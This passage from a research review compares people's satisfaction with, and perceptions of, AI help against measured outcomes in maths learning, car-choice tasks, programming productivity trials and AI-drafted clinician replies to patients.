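The experiment was small, and it tested people straight after each lecture, so it can't show what they remembered a week later. It also had no group without AI. The researchers considered one unnecessary because students could ignore the AI text. A third of the students wrote their own notes when structured ones were available, so the low average for structured notes includes people who didn't use them.

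### A chatbot that gives answers and one that gives hints

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports a much larger experiment that tested students without AI after they had practised with it. It involved nearly 1,000 pupils aged roughly 14 to 17 at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on problems, and then they took an exam without notes or computers. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice, which each class kept for all four sessions.

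One group had only their books and notes. Another had GPT Base, a chat window running GPT-4 with instructions to tutor pupils and follow their requests. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints step by step and never reveal the full solution. Its prompt also contained the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers.

| Estimated average score | Books and notes | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
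|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with any AI available | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Exam, without AI | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

Pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group in practice, then 17% lower on the exam, a loss of 5.4 percentage points (95% interval about 1 to 10). Pupils with GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high as the control group in practice but did no better on the exam (interval for the difference about −3 to +2 points). Hints avoided the harm, but the very large gain in practice led to no detectable gain in what pupils could do alone.

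The two chatbots differed in accuracy as well as in how much of the answer they gave away. When the researchers asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each problem, it was right only 51% of the time, so pupils might have done worse because it taught them wrong methods. The researchers could test this because every exam problem had a closely related practice problem. If wrong methods were to blame, pupils' scores should have fallen most on exam problems whose practice versions GPT Base often got wrong. The researchers found no such pattern for logical errors, but weak evidence of one for arithmetic errors (p < 0.1).

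Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils were mainly copying. About 31% of first messages to GPT Base asked for the answer, and many others pasted in the question. With GPT Tutor, pupils sent more messages and increasingly offered their own answers for it to check. Practice scores counted towards pupils' final grades, which gave them a reason to copy. Someone who chooses to use an assistant to learn something might copy less.

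The study was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 under a new title, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which matches the results better because only the unrestricted chatbot lowered exam scores. The researchers varied what the chatbot revealed rather than the length of its answers, so the study doesn't show whether long answers harm learning. A full solution to a short algebra problem may take fewer words than a series of hints.

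### What pupils thought they had learned

After each exam, Bastani and colleagues asked pupils how much they had learned and how well they had done. Pupils who had used GPT Base did worse than the control group but did not report doing worse.

The survey is too imprecise to show whether pupils noticed the loss. Pupils with better previous grades scored higher and also believed they had done better, which gives a rough idea of how closely beliefs followed scores. On that basis, a loss of 5.4 points should have lowered the measure of perceived performance by about 0.10. The estimated change was −0.02, with a 95% interval from about −0.17 to 0.13. That interval includes the expected drop, so pupils may have noticed the loss about as much as we would expect.

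The evidence of overestimation is better for GPT Tutor. Its users rated their own exam performance higher than the control group rated its own (0.13, p < 0.05), although the two groups' scores were almost the same. They also considered the practice more useful preparation. Pupils could easily overestimate how well they had done after a practice session in which they solved most of the problems with help. Each pupil had the same kind of practice in all four sessions, so none could compare their own exam results after practising with and without the AI.

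People misjudged their learning before they had chatbots. In a 2019 study of university physics classes by Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, which Bastani and colleagues cite, students learned more when they worked on problems in class than when they listened to a lecture, but they felt they had learned less. Students can mistake the ease of following a clear lecture for learning, while struggling with a problem feels less productive even when it teaches them more.

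The SMART paper cites work from 2011 and 2016 in which students also could not predict whether they would learn more by practising one topic at a time or by mixing topics. If people misjudge lectures and study methods they have known for years, they probably can't judge an AI explanation much better after reading it once. Their ratings may partly measure how easy the explanation felt to follow.

### Tutors that give a little at a time

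AI help can improve learning as well as practice scores, at least when it comes as hints. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to practise algebra or statistics with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the people with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those without any. Learning gains and time spent did not differ significantly between the two kinds of hint. "Equivalent" is a little too strong, because a study of this size could miss a modest difference.

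Students may not learn more from a more capable model. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of many studies, found no significant difference in learning outcomes between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and those that used ChatGPT-4. It attributes this to exercises that rarely needed the newer model's extra ability. The studies also differed in many other ways, which makes a small advantage hard to detect, and the comparison doesn't cover 2026 models.

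One successful AI tutor kept its answers short. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* describes a trial by Gregory Kestin, a physics lecturer who also worked on the 2019 study of lectures. He and his colleagues found that ChatGPT tends to be "long-winded", so they told their tutor to use no more than a few sentences to avoid overloading students. They also told it to reveal the solution one step at a time and to encourage students to try a step before it gave the answer.

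Kestin credits this combination for the tutor's success. The instruction to be brief may well have helped, but the trial can't show how much, because the tutor also withheld each step until the student had tried it. A tutor could be just as brief while giving the answer, which is what many of the Turkish pupils asked GPT Base to do.

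## Product research and programming: satisfaction against speed and accuracy

People choosing a car or fixing a program usually want to finish the task and don't mind if they learn little from it. Researchers can therefore time them and check their results while the AI is still available. Several studies have compared speed and accuracy with satisfaction, with how often people used the AI's suggestions, or with how much faster people felt they worked. Companies can collect these last three measures far more cheaply than they can run an experiment, so it is useful to know when they can substitute for measuring performance.

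None of these studies compared longer answers with shorter ones. Most are assistance studies, and some compared different models or ways of displaying answers.

### Choosing between two cars

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 90 people in the United States, recruited in spring 2023, chose vehicles for an imaginary delivery business. Each of five tasks offered two SUVs, and the right choice was the one with more cargo space for its length. The researchers randomly gave participants either ordinary Bing search results or written answers from GPT-3.5. The AI tool couldn't hold a conversation, search the web or link to sources.

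For the first four tasks, the researchers drew pairs from eight popular SUVs that GPT-3.5 usually described correctly. The last task included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. GPT-3.5 tended to give this car's cargo space with the rear seats up, although the task called for the space with the seats folded down, so it often named the wrong vehicle.

| Measure | Search engine | AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
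| Queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct choices, first four tasks | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct choices, last task | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience (1–5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

People who used the AI tool were much more satisfied than those who used search. On the first four tasks they had good reason to be, since they took half as long and chose correctly about as often. But they gave their ratings after the last task, in which more than half of them chose the wrong car, and they still rated their results about as reliable as the search group rated theirs (p = 0.91). The survey alone would not have revealed that the tool had misled many of them.

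The AI group saved time by packing more into each question, but this also exposed them to the AI's mistake. On the last task, 30 of the group's 51 members asked a single question, and 23 of those got a wrong answer. Most of the 23 had pasted in the task's question, while the seven who got a right answer tended to use their own words. All 11 people who sent four or more queries got right answers. Nobody who received a wrong answer tried to check it with another query, and everyone chose the car that the AI's answers favoured.

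If people always follow the tool this closely, it has to be right more than about 93% of the time to match the search group's accuracy. The researchers picked the 4Runner because the tool made an error about it, so the experiment can't show how often a tool reaches that level. Today's assistants can look up a car's dimensions and link to the page, which probably makes this mistake rarer.

The participants also had little reason to check. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that they earned a flat $4 with no bonus for good choices. Someone spending her own money on a car might ask a second question. The sample is also a problem, because the reported statistics for the last task fit 51 people in the AI group and only 29 in the search group, which leaves out ten of the 90 recruits. If some people gave up because searching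 was tedious, the searchers who remained may have been unusually careful. That could explain part of the 46-percentage-point gap in accuracy, but hardly all of it.

### Colouring the doubtful numbers

In a second experiment, with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues kept the wording of the AI's answers the same and changed only the colour behind the measurements. A red background meant the model had given a number a probability of 50% or less, and a green one meant more than 50%. The researchers used the older GPT-3 because these probabilities weren't available for GPT-3.5. One group saw no colours, one saw only the red warnings, and one saw both colours. Everyone made two easy choices and then a third for which the first AI answer was likely to contain an error.

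| Display | Correct choices, third task | Reliability rating (1–5) | Experience rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No colours | 26% | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Red only | 53% | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Red and green | 58% | 4.0 | 3.7 |

Either kind of highlighting roughly doubled accuracy on the third task, mainly because people who saw a red number asked a follow-up question. In the two groups with highlighting, 24 people started the second task with a question comparing both cars on both dimensions, and 5 of them followed up. On the third task, 31 people started that way and 15 followed up. Without highlighting, 2 of 19 people followed up on either task. The extra questions took some time, but most people asked them only when they had a reason to.

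A developer who relied on the ratings would not have chosen the better display. Average ratings were slightly lower with colours than without, although none of the differences was statistically significant (two had p-values of 0.06). The warnings may have made people think more about reliability, since those who saw them complained more often about the lack of sources. A display that helps people notice errors could therefore make a tool seem less reliable.

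The colours were probably more informative here than they would be in ordinary use. The researchers had given GPT-3 the true measurements for every query except the first in the third task, so people who asked again got correct numbers. Normally, a model might repeat its mistake, or assign high confidence to a wrong number, which would then appear in green. Even with this help, more than 40% of the people who saw colours chose the wrong car. Still, the result fits the earlier finding by Steyvers and colleagues that a few accurate words about certainty helped people judge answers when longer explanations did not.

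### Accepted suggestions and working programs

Programmers accept an AI's suggestion by pressing a key, so programming tools can count acceptances without asking anyone for an opinion. According to *AIDev* (2026), earlier work found that acceptance was a better predictor of how productive programmers felt than rough measures of their output were, though feeling productive may differ from being productive.

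Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, tested this with 243 programmers, about 80% of them computer science students. Participants had 35 minutes to complete as many short Python tasks as they could from a pool of 17. The tasks included puzzles like those in job interviews, rearranging tables of data, and filling in unfinished code, such as a login system that stores passwords securely. Participants had either no AI or one of seven set-ups, three with autocomplete and four with chat. The AI had no access to the task unless the programmer typed it in, as in real use.

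The outcomes were how many programs passed hidden tests and how long each one took. The software also logged how often people accepted autocomplete suggestions or copied code from chat replies. These logs record use, although Mozannar and colleagues call them "preference" metrics. At the end, participants rated the AI's helpfulness from 1 to 10. The table combines autocomplete and chat for each model except GPT-4o, which participants used only through chat.

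| Model | Time per task, compared with no AI | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied from | Helpfulness (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o | −60 seconds | – | – | 6.9 |

Participants without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task. Only GPT-3.5 reduced that time by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.04), and no model led people to complete significantly more tasks. The researchers suspect that 35 minutes was too short for people working faster to finish another task.

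People used CodeLlama-34b's suggestions least and rated it lowest, but they seem to have worked faster with it than with the smaller CodeLlama-7b. In chat, the difference in speed was 22.8% (95% interval 2.8% to 38.7%). Participants' comments suggest why they disliked the larger model. Its chat replies took about ten seconds to appear, twice as long as those from CodeLlama-7b or GPT-3.5, and 54% of comments on its autocomplete were complaints that suggestions ignored the context.

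Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences don't correlate with their performance. That is a lot to infer from so few models, and the mismatch depends mostly on one of them, CodeLlama-34b. Its lower acceptance rate compared with CodeLlama-7b could be chance (p = 0.19), and GPT-3.5 had both the highest rates of use and the largest time saving. It is safer to conclude that ranking models by use or ratings can put them in the wrong order, and that programmers' opinion of the AI explains how much they use it better than their performance does.

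The comparison between chat and autocomplete supports this. Participants rated chat as much more helpful than autocomplete (p < 0.001), but they performed about equally well with both when the underlying model was similar. A company that chose based on ratings would pick chat, but its programmers wouldn't be noticeably faster.

Whether programmers keep accepted code is more informative than whether they accept it, because they sometimes accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted, then delete it. After 15, 30 and 60 seconds, accepted code from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b was still there more often than code from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the order of the time savings. A company could measure this as easily as acceptance, though code can also remain because nobody has noticed its bug.

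Some participants complained that long chat replies took too much time to read, and one wanted only code unless the user asked for an explanation. Autocomplete users complained about large chunks of code and about suggestions that stopped partway through a function. The researchers randomly capped suggestions at between 10 and 120 tokens but didn't assign different caps to different groups, so comparing the groups can't show which length worked best.

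### Forecast, felt and measured speed

Students solving short exercises may gain more from AI than experts working on programs they know well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial with 16 such experts, run at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

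Each developer listed real bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The equivalent of a coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. They completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. When they were allowed AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers estimated the change in time as

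$$S=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI not allowed}]}-1$$

A value of −50% would mean that tasks took half as long with AI.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers, before each task | −24% |
| Estimate by the developers, after the study | −20% |
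| Measured | +19% (interval +2% to +39%) |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the developers believed it had taken about 80. Using the tools barely changed their expectations.

The developers also recorded the measured times, logging how long they spent on each task. People can keep a fairly accurate log and still misjudge how AI changed the total. No developer did the same task both with and without AI, so each had to compare the recorded time with a guess at how long the task would otherwise have taken. They predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longer, with forecasts correlating with actual times at 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't, but they misjudged the difference AI made.

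One possible explanation is that working with AI feels easier. Some developers said it took less effort, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that people were trading speed for ease. Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible on the screen. Someone who types less could easily think they had saved time.

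The trial doesn't show that AI slows programmers in general. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites randomized trials in which developers finished tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI. Becker and colleagues note, however, that these trials used artificial tasks. In one, programmers built a very basic web server, a task that had probably appeared many times in AI models' training data. The METR developers already knew their code well and had high standards to meet, which left less for AI to contribute. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

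### What changed with newer tools

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task with little supervision. The trial included ten developers from the first study, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they consider the results unreliable.

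The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI saved time. But the early 2025 estimate was that AI slowed the returning developers down, and the researchers think AI now probably speeds developers up by more than these figures suggest.

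The main problem is that many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they kept some tasks out of the study to avoid doing them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would save her 20% of her time, but if she withholds those four tasks, the study will show no saving.

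This had already happened on a smaller scale in the first trial. A participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* about holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. For the second trial, METR (2026) also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people more selective. One developer in that trial finished none of the tasks the coin flip assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken.

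A fixed task avoids some of these problems because participants can't choose what to submit. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. Those randomly assigned to Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. This is good evidence that newer models can help people more on such a task, but it doesn't show how much time either model saves compared with working alone.

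### How fast people feel in 2026

People's own estimates have risen faster than the measured gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the value of their work with AI were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times its value without AI, depending on how the question was worded. Speed and value can differ because AI makes some low-value tasks quick enough to be worth doing. For example, a researcher may build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week without having much need for it.

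Working three times as fast would cut the time for a task by 67%, compared with the 18% or 4% in the second trial. We can't use this gap to measure how much people still overestimate their time savings, because the trial excluded many of the tasks where AI saves the most time, and the survey covered different people. Only about 2% of those invited by email responded, and they may have been unusually enthusiastic about AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR suspects that knowing about the 2025 trial made them more realistic, but it may also have made them too pessimistic.

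Estimates from inside AI companies can be even higher. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR, which had spent weeks examining the company's data, considered the polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Because this measures the company's progress and not how fast each person works, the speedup for an individual could be well above two times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate closely.

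*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of studies on AI coding assistants, found a similar but smaller difference in the broader research literature. Results based on perceived productivity were more often positive than results based on objective measures. But people don't always overrate AI. Five of the eight results that assessed the tools themselves were negative, even though productivity results tended to be positive.

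Objective measures can also mislead if they count the wrong thing. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of developers surveyed said AI tools had made them more productive, and logged typing increased more over time among AI users than among non-users. The study used the number of characters typed as a proxy for productivity, but a developer who types more may have either finished more work or written longer code to do the same job.

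### The time it takes to review AI code

Someone still has to check the code an AI writes. In METR's 2025 trial, developers spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up AI output when they were allowed to use AI, and another 4% waiting for it. Most said they had to make major changes to the AI's code. They also wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI. Becker and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra lines came from developers taking on bigger versions of the tasks or contributed to the slowdown.

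Newer tools produce much more code. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes an MIT and Wharton School study of more than 100,000 developers. Agents that work alongside the programmer increased lines of code by 741% and pull requests, which are proposed changes for colleagues to review, by 65%, but software releases rose by only 20%. The researchers attribute the gap to "human bottlenecks" later in the work. In a survey by the software company GitLab, 85% of 1,528 respondents agreed that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing and validating it. Releases are a limited measure, since a single release can contain more improvements than before, but the increase in code overstates the increase in finished software.

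Direct evidence on review times is mixed. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* identifies three results on the time until someone reviewed or approved a pull request: one significant increase, one significant decrease and one that was not significant. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout of two coding agents, cites controlled experiments in which programmers spent considerable time verifying AI output. Time to approval is also a crude measure of time spent reviewing, because a pull request may wait two days for a colleague who then reads it in five minutes. Hospital software, by contrast, can record how long a clinician spends reading an AI-drafted message.

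## AI-drafted replies to patients: longer messages and clinicians' time

Many health systems let patients message their doctors through a secure website called a patient portal, and some now use AI to draft the replies. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, describe how this works at UC San Diego Health. When a patient asks about a prescription, a test result, paperwork or something more general, GPT-4 drafts a reply, usually within a minute. The draft appears beside the patient's message. The physician clicks "Start with Draft" to edit it or "Start Blank Reply" to write a new one, then sends the reply.

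The patient reads only what the physician sends, but the physician has to read the whole draft, including the parts she will delete, and is responsible for any mistake she misses. She does this many times a day. In the studies by Kim and by Cavalier described below, the people who rated the replies never had to check them.

### How patients and reviewers rated the drafts

In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 30 laypeople rate their satisfaction with replies to 59 real patient questions from clinicians and from a GPT model at Stanford. On a five-point scale, the AI's replies averaged 3.96 and the clinicians' 3.05. The AI's replies were also almost six times as long, at 1,471 characters compared with 254. A reply of that length takes about a minute to read at 240 words a minute. That is little time for a patient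 who receives one, but a clinician who has to check 20 such drafts a day would spend about 20 minutes on reading alone.

Among the clinicians' replies, longer ones got higher satisfaction ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length (199 characters) was associated with a 0.23 standard deviation increase in satisfaction (p = 0.002). Among the AI's replies, the corresponding increase was 0.10 standard deviations, which could be chance (p = 0.16). Kim and colleagues suggest that people were dissatisfied with extremely brief replies. That would fit the French arena votes, where length mattered most in comparisons between short answers.

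The evidence for this explanation is thin, though. By a rough calculation, the difference between 0.23 and 0.10 could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.2). Clinicians in internal medicine wrote the shortest replies, averaging 146 characters, and in that specialty length had no detectable link with satisfaction. The analysis also can't show whether people would still prefer the AI's replies at equal length, because few of the clinicians' replies were close to the AI's in length.

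*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger survey, which randomly assigned the text people read. In late 2023, 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system read imaginary exchanges in which a patient wanted a refill, asked about a side effect, or had a scan showing a possible cancer. Physicians wrote one set of replies, and GPT-3.5 drafted another that physicians lightly edited. On a five-point scale, people rated the AI-drafted replies 0.30 points higher for satisfaction, 0.28 for usefulness and 0.43 for how cared for they felt.

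The random assignment shows that the text caused the difference, but not which aspect of the text did. The AI's replies tended to be longer, more detailed and probably more empathetic, and the researchers couldn't separate the effects of these qualities because they had only one reply from each source per topic. They tested the effect of the label separately. Telling people that AI had written a reply lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with telling them that their clinician had, regardless of who wrote it. An AI reply labelled as AI would therefore still score about 0.17 points higher than a clinician's reply labelled as a clinician's.

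Health professionals have often preferred AI replies too. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review, describes a comparison of chatbot and physician answers to 195 questions from a public online forum. Professional evaluators preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of evaluations, and the chatbot's answers were again substantially longer.

People don't always prefer AI-drafted replies. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarizes 23 studies, most of which used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In one, by Reynolds and others, seven dermatology physicians and three non-physicians usually preferred physicians' replies to GPT-3.5's and rated the physicians' replies more empathetic. In another, by Baxter and others, the AI's replies to 50 messages from unhappy patients were about three times as long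 as the clinicians' and could have made an emotional exchange worse.

### Time spent reading and writing

Tai-Seale and colleagues measured how the drafts affected physicians' time. In summer 2023, 52 primary care physicians volunteered to use them. The researchers randomly assigned 25 to get access immediately and 27 to get it three weeks later, and compared both groups with 70 colleagues who had not volunteered. Logs from the records software covered 10,679 replies. The study tested the effect of giving physicians drafts, so it doesn't compare long drafts with short ones.

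| Measure | Estimated change with access to drafts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time reading before starting a reply | +21.8% | +5.2% to +41.0% |
| Time from starting a reply to sending it | −5.9% | −16.6% to +6.2% |
| Length of the reply sent | +17.9% | +10.1% to +26.2% |

Reading the draft counts as reading time, because reply time starts only when the physician clicks a button. Before they had drafts, physicians in the first group typically spent 26 seconds reading and 70 seconds replying. The 21.8% increase in reading time adds about six seconds, and the 5.9% decrease in reply time, if real, removes about four, so the drafts made very little difference to the total. The researchers had hoped to find a 20% saving, but the interval for reply time rules out one that large.

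These estimates include replies to messages that had no draft and replies for which the physician ignored the draft, so they measure the overall effect of a hospital turning the feature on. When physicians did read a draft, it probably added more than six seconds to their reading time.

In one exchange, a patient wrote about pain in a knee and an elbow. The AI drafted a 103-word reply that welcomed the improvement in the knee, suggested considering an X-ray or physical therapy for the elbow, and explained where test results would appear. The physician kept the sentence about the knee and replaced nearly everything else. Her 59-word reply was more definite, telling the patient that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without an injury and that she would rather examine the elbow first. She had to spend time reading the whole draft, which saved her from writing only one sentence.

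A Dutch hospital found a similar shift from writing to reading. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025), 100 clinicians in 14 specialties sent 919 replies between March and June 2024. GPT-4 wrote the drafts. Clinicians started from the draft 58% of the time, but discarded almost all of it in more than half of those cases. The table shows medians, so the two stages don't add up to the total.

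| How the clinician replied | Seconds before starting | Seconds writing or editing | Total seconds | Words sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank page | 34 | 88 | 157 | 34 |
| From a draft, mostly discarded | 54 | 100 | 171 | 37 |
| From a draft, partly or wholly kept | 53 | 74 | 153 | 54 |
| Short drafts among those kept | 56 | 43 | 117 | 35 |
| Long drafts among those kept | 55 | 145 | 198 | 91 |

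When clinicians kept at least part of a draft, they spent 19 seconds longer before starting to reply and 14 seconds less writing. The total times of 153 and 157 seconds did not differ significantly (p = 0.69), but replies that used a draft were about 60% longer.

The rows for short and long drafts suggest that draft length affects how long clinicians take to reply. With a short draft (15 to 42 words), clinicians finished in 117 seconds and sent 35 words. From a blank page, they took 157 seconds to send almost the same number. Short drafts may save time, and the extra text in longer ones may cancel that saving. But clinicians chose when to use a draft, and the easiest questions probably received the shortest drafts. Only 53 replies used a short draft, so the comparison is a good reason to run a trial of shorter drafts but doesn't establish that they save time.

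Drafts can also take up time when a message needs no reply. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* followed 75 staff at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. The AI drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response, and staff used only 19.4% of the drafts. Physicians preferred shorter drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones. Turnaround time fell by 6.76%, so patients may have heard back slightly sooner, but turnaround includes waiting and is a poor measure of how long staff worked.

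### Less burdened without being faster

These results are fairly typical. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) cover 35 studies of AI drafts, published between 2023 and 2025, in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. They conclude that drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, that clinicians used few drafts and edited nearly all the ones they used, and that measured time savings were inconsistent. Many clinicians still felt less burdened. This review and the one by Hu and colleagues shouldn't count as independent confirmation, because the same research group wrote both and they cover some of the same studies.

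Hu and colleagues describe a pilot by Garcia and others in which 162 clinicians used about 20% of the drafts on average. Reading and writing times didn't change, but scores for workload and work exhaustion fell significantly. This benefit is surprisingly broad, given that clinicians didn't use most of the drafts. Perhaps the drafts helped with the messages that clinicians found most tiring. Clinicians may also have welcomed any attempt to deal with their inbox, or those who liked the tool may have been more likely to complete the surveys, which covered 73 of the 162.

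The relief could be real even if the drafts saved no time. METR's programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, but clinicians don't always claim to be faster. In a survey of 40 clinicians by Yan and others, also in the review, 72% believed the drafts could reduce mental effort, but only 41% believed they could reduce time in the inbox. Starting from an imperfect draft may be less tiring than starting from nothing. A hospital could reasonably pay for the drafts to reduce burnout, but it would be disappointed if it expected physicians to see more patients.

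One physician at UC San Diego liked the "empathic tone" of the AI drafts and felt better sending such messages. Others found the drafts "overly nice" or too quick to recommend an appointment.

### How much of a newer draft a clinician would keep

Most of the timing data come from GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, and clinicians rate newer models' drafts more highly. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians scored drafts for 51 messages without knowing their source. Drafts from the hospital's records software averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.27 for a system using GPT-4.1 and 4.39 for one using Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a four-point scale of how much editing a draft seemed to need, the records software scored 2.38 and the other two systems scored 1.46 and 1.41. These results are encouraging, but the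 clinicians only estimated the editing effort, and nobody timed them.

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated editing by comparing AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written. A fine-tuned model checked each sentence of the clinician's reply for matching content in the draft. Suppose the clinician's reply has $r$ sentences, the draft has $d$, and $m$ of them match. The clinician then has to add $r-m$ sentences and delete $d-m$. The score is

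$$F_1=\frac{2m}{r+d}=1-\frac{(r-m)+(d-m)}{r+d}$$

The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt listing the themes that clinicians usually cover, scored 0.26 on a set of 100 partly synthetic messages. The score measures the reduction in edits relative to $r+d$, the number needed to delete the whole draft and then write the reply. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret 0.26 as a 26% reduction in edits, but a clinician writing without AI has no draft to delete and needs only $r$.

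Gemini's drafts contained 43% of what the clinician wanted, but only 20% of the drafts' content matched it. At these averages, the draft for a ten-sentence reply would have about 21 sentences, of which four match. The clinician would write six sentences instead of ten, but would also have to delete 17. Ignoring the time to read the draft, she saves effort only if deleting a sentence takes less than about a quarter of the effort of writing one. That seems likely because she can delete a whole paragraph at once, but she has to read it first to know she doesn't want it.

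Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), a press release about this research, reports that physicians may spend more time editing drafts than they would need to write the replies themselves. The calculation shows how that could be true despite a "26% reduction", but the study didn't measure anyone's time.

The method probably also overstates how much clinicians would change. It compares the draft with a reply written by someone who hadn't seen the draft, and a clinician may accept a sensible sentence that she wouldn't have written. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, it scored only 0.24, slightly below Gemini's score. Clinicians agreed much more on the themes of a reply (0.62) than on its exact content.

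The themes also show that the extra text in drafts often isn't what a clinician would have added. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies. Small models that a hospital can run on its own computers did so in 2% of their drafts when given no special guidance. The same models included a medical assessment in 89% of drafts and a treatment plan in 82%, compared with 34% and 19% for clinicians. If a patient writes that her back hurts, a clinician may need to ask where before giving any advice. A draft that explains three possible causes and recommends stretching is longer and may look more helpful, but it leaves out that question.

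### Errors that get past the reviewer

A clinician who skims a long draft saves time but may send a mistake. In one study from the review by Hu and colleagues, Shan Chen and others had radiation oncologists assess GPT-4's draft replies to 100 invented patient messages. About 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Physicians also reported that the drafts made them more efficient, so feeling efficient doesn't mean a draft is safe to send.

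The risk to patients depends on how many of these errors clinicians catch. How much they edit is somewhat reassuring. In a pilot by Afshar and others, also in the review, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no change. But a clinician could edit a draft's tone without checking its facts, and leave a wrong dose in place.

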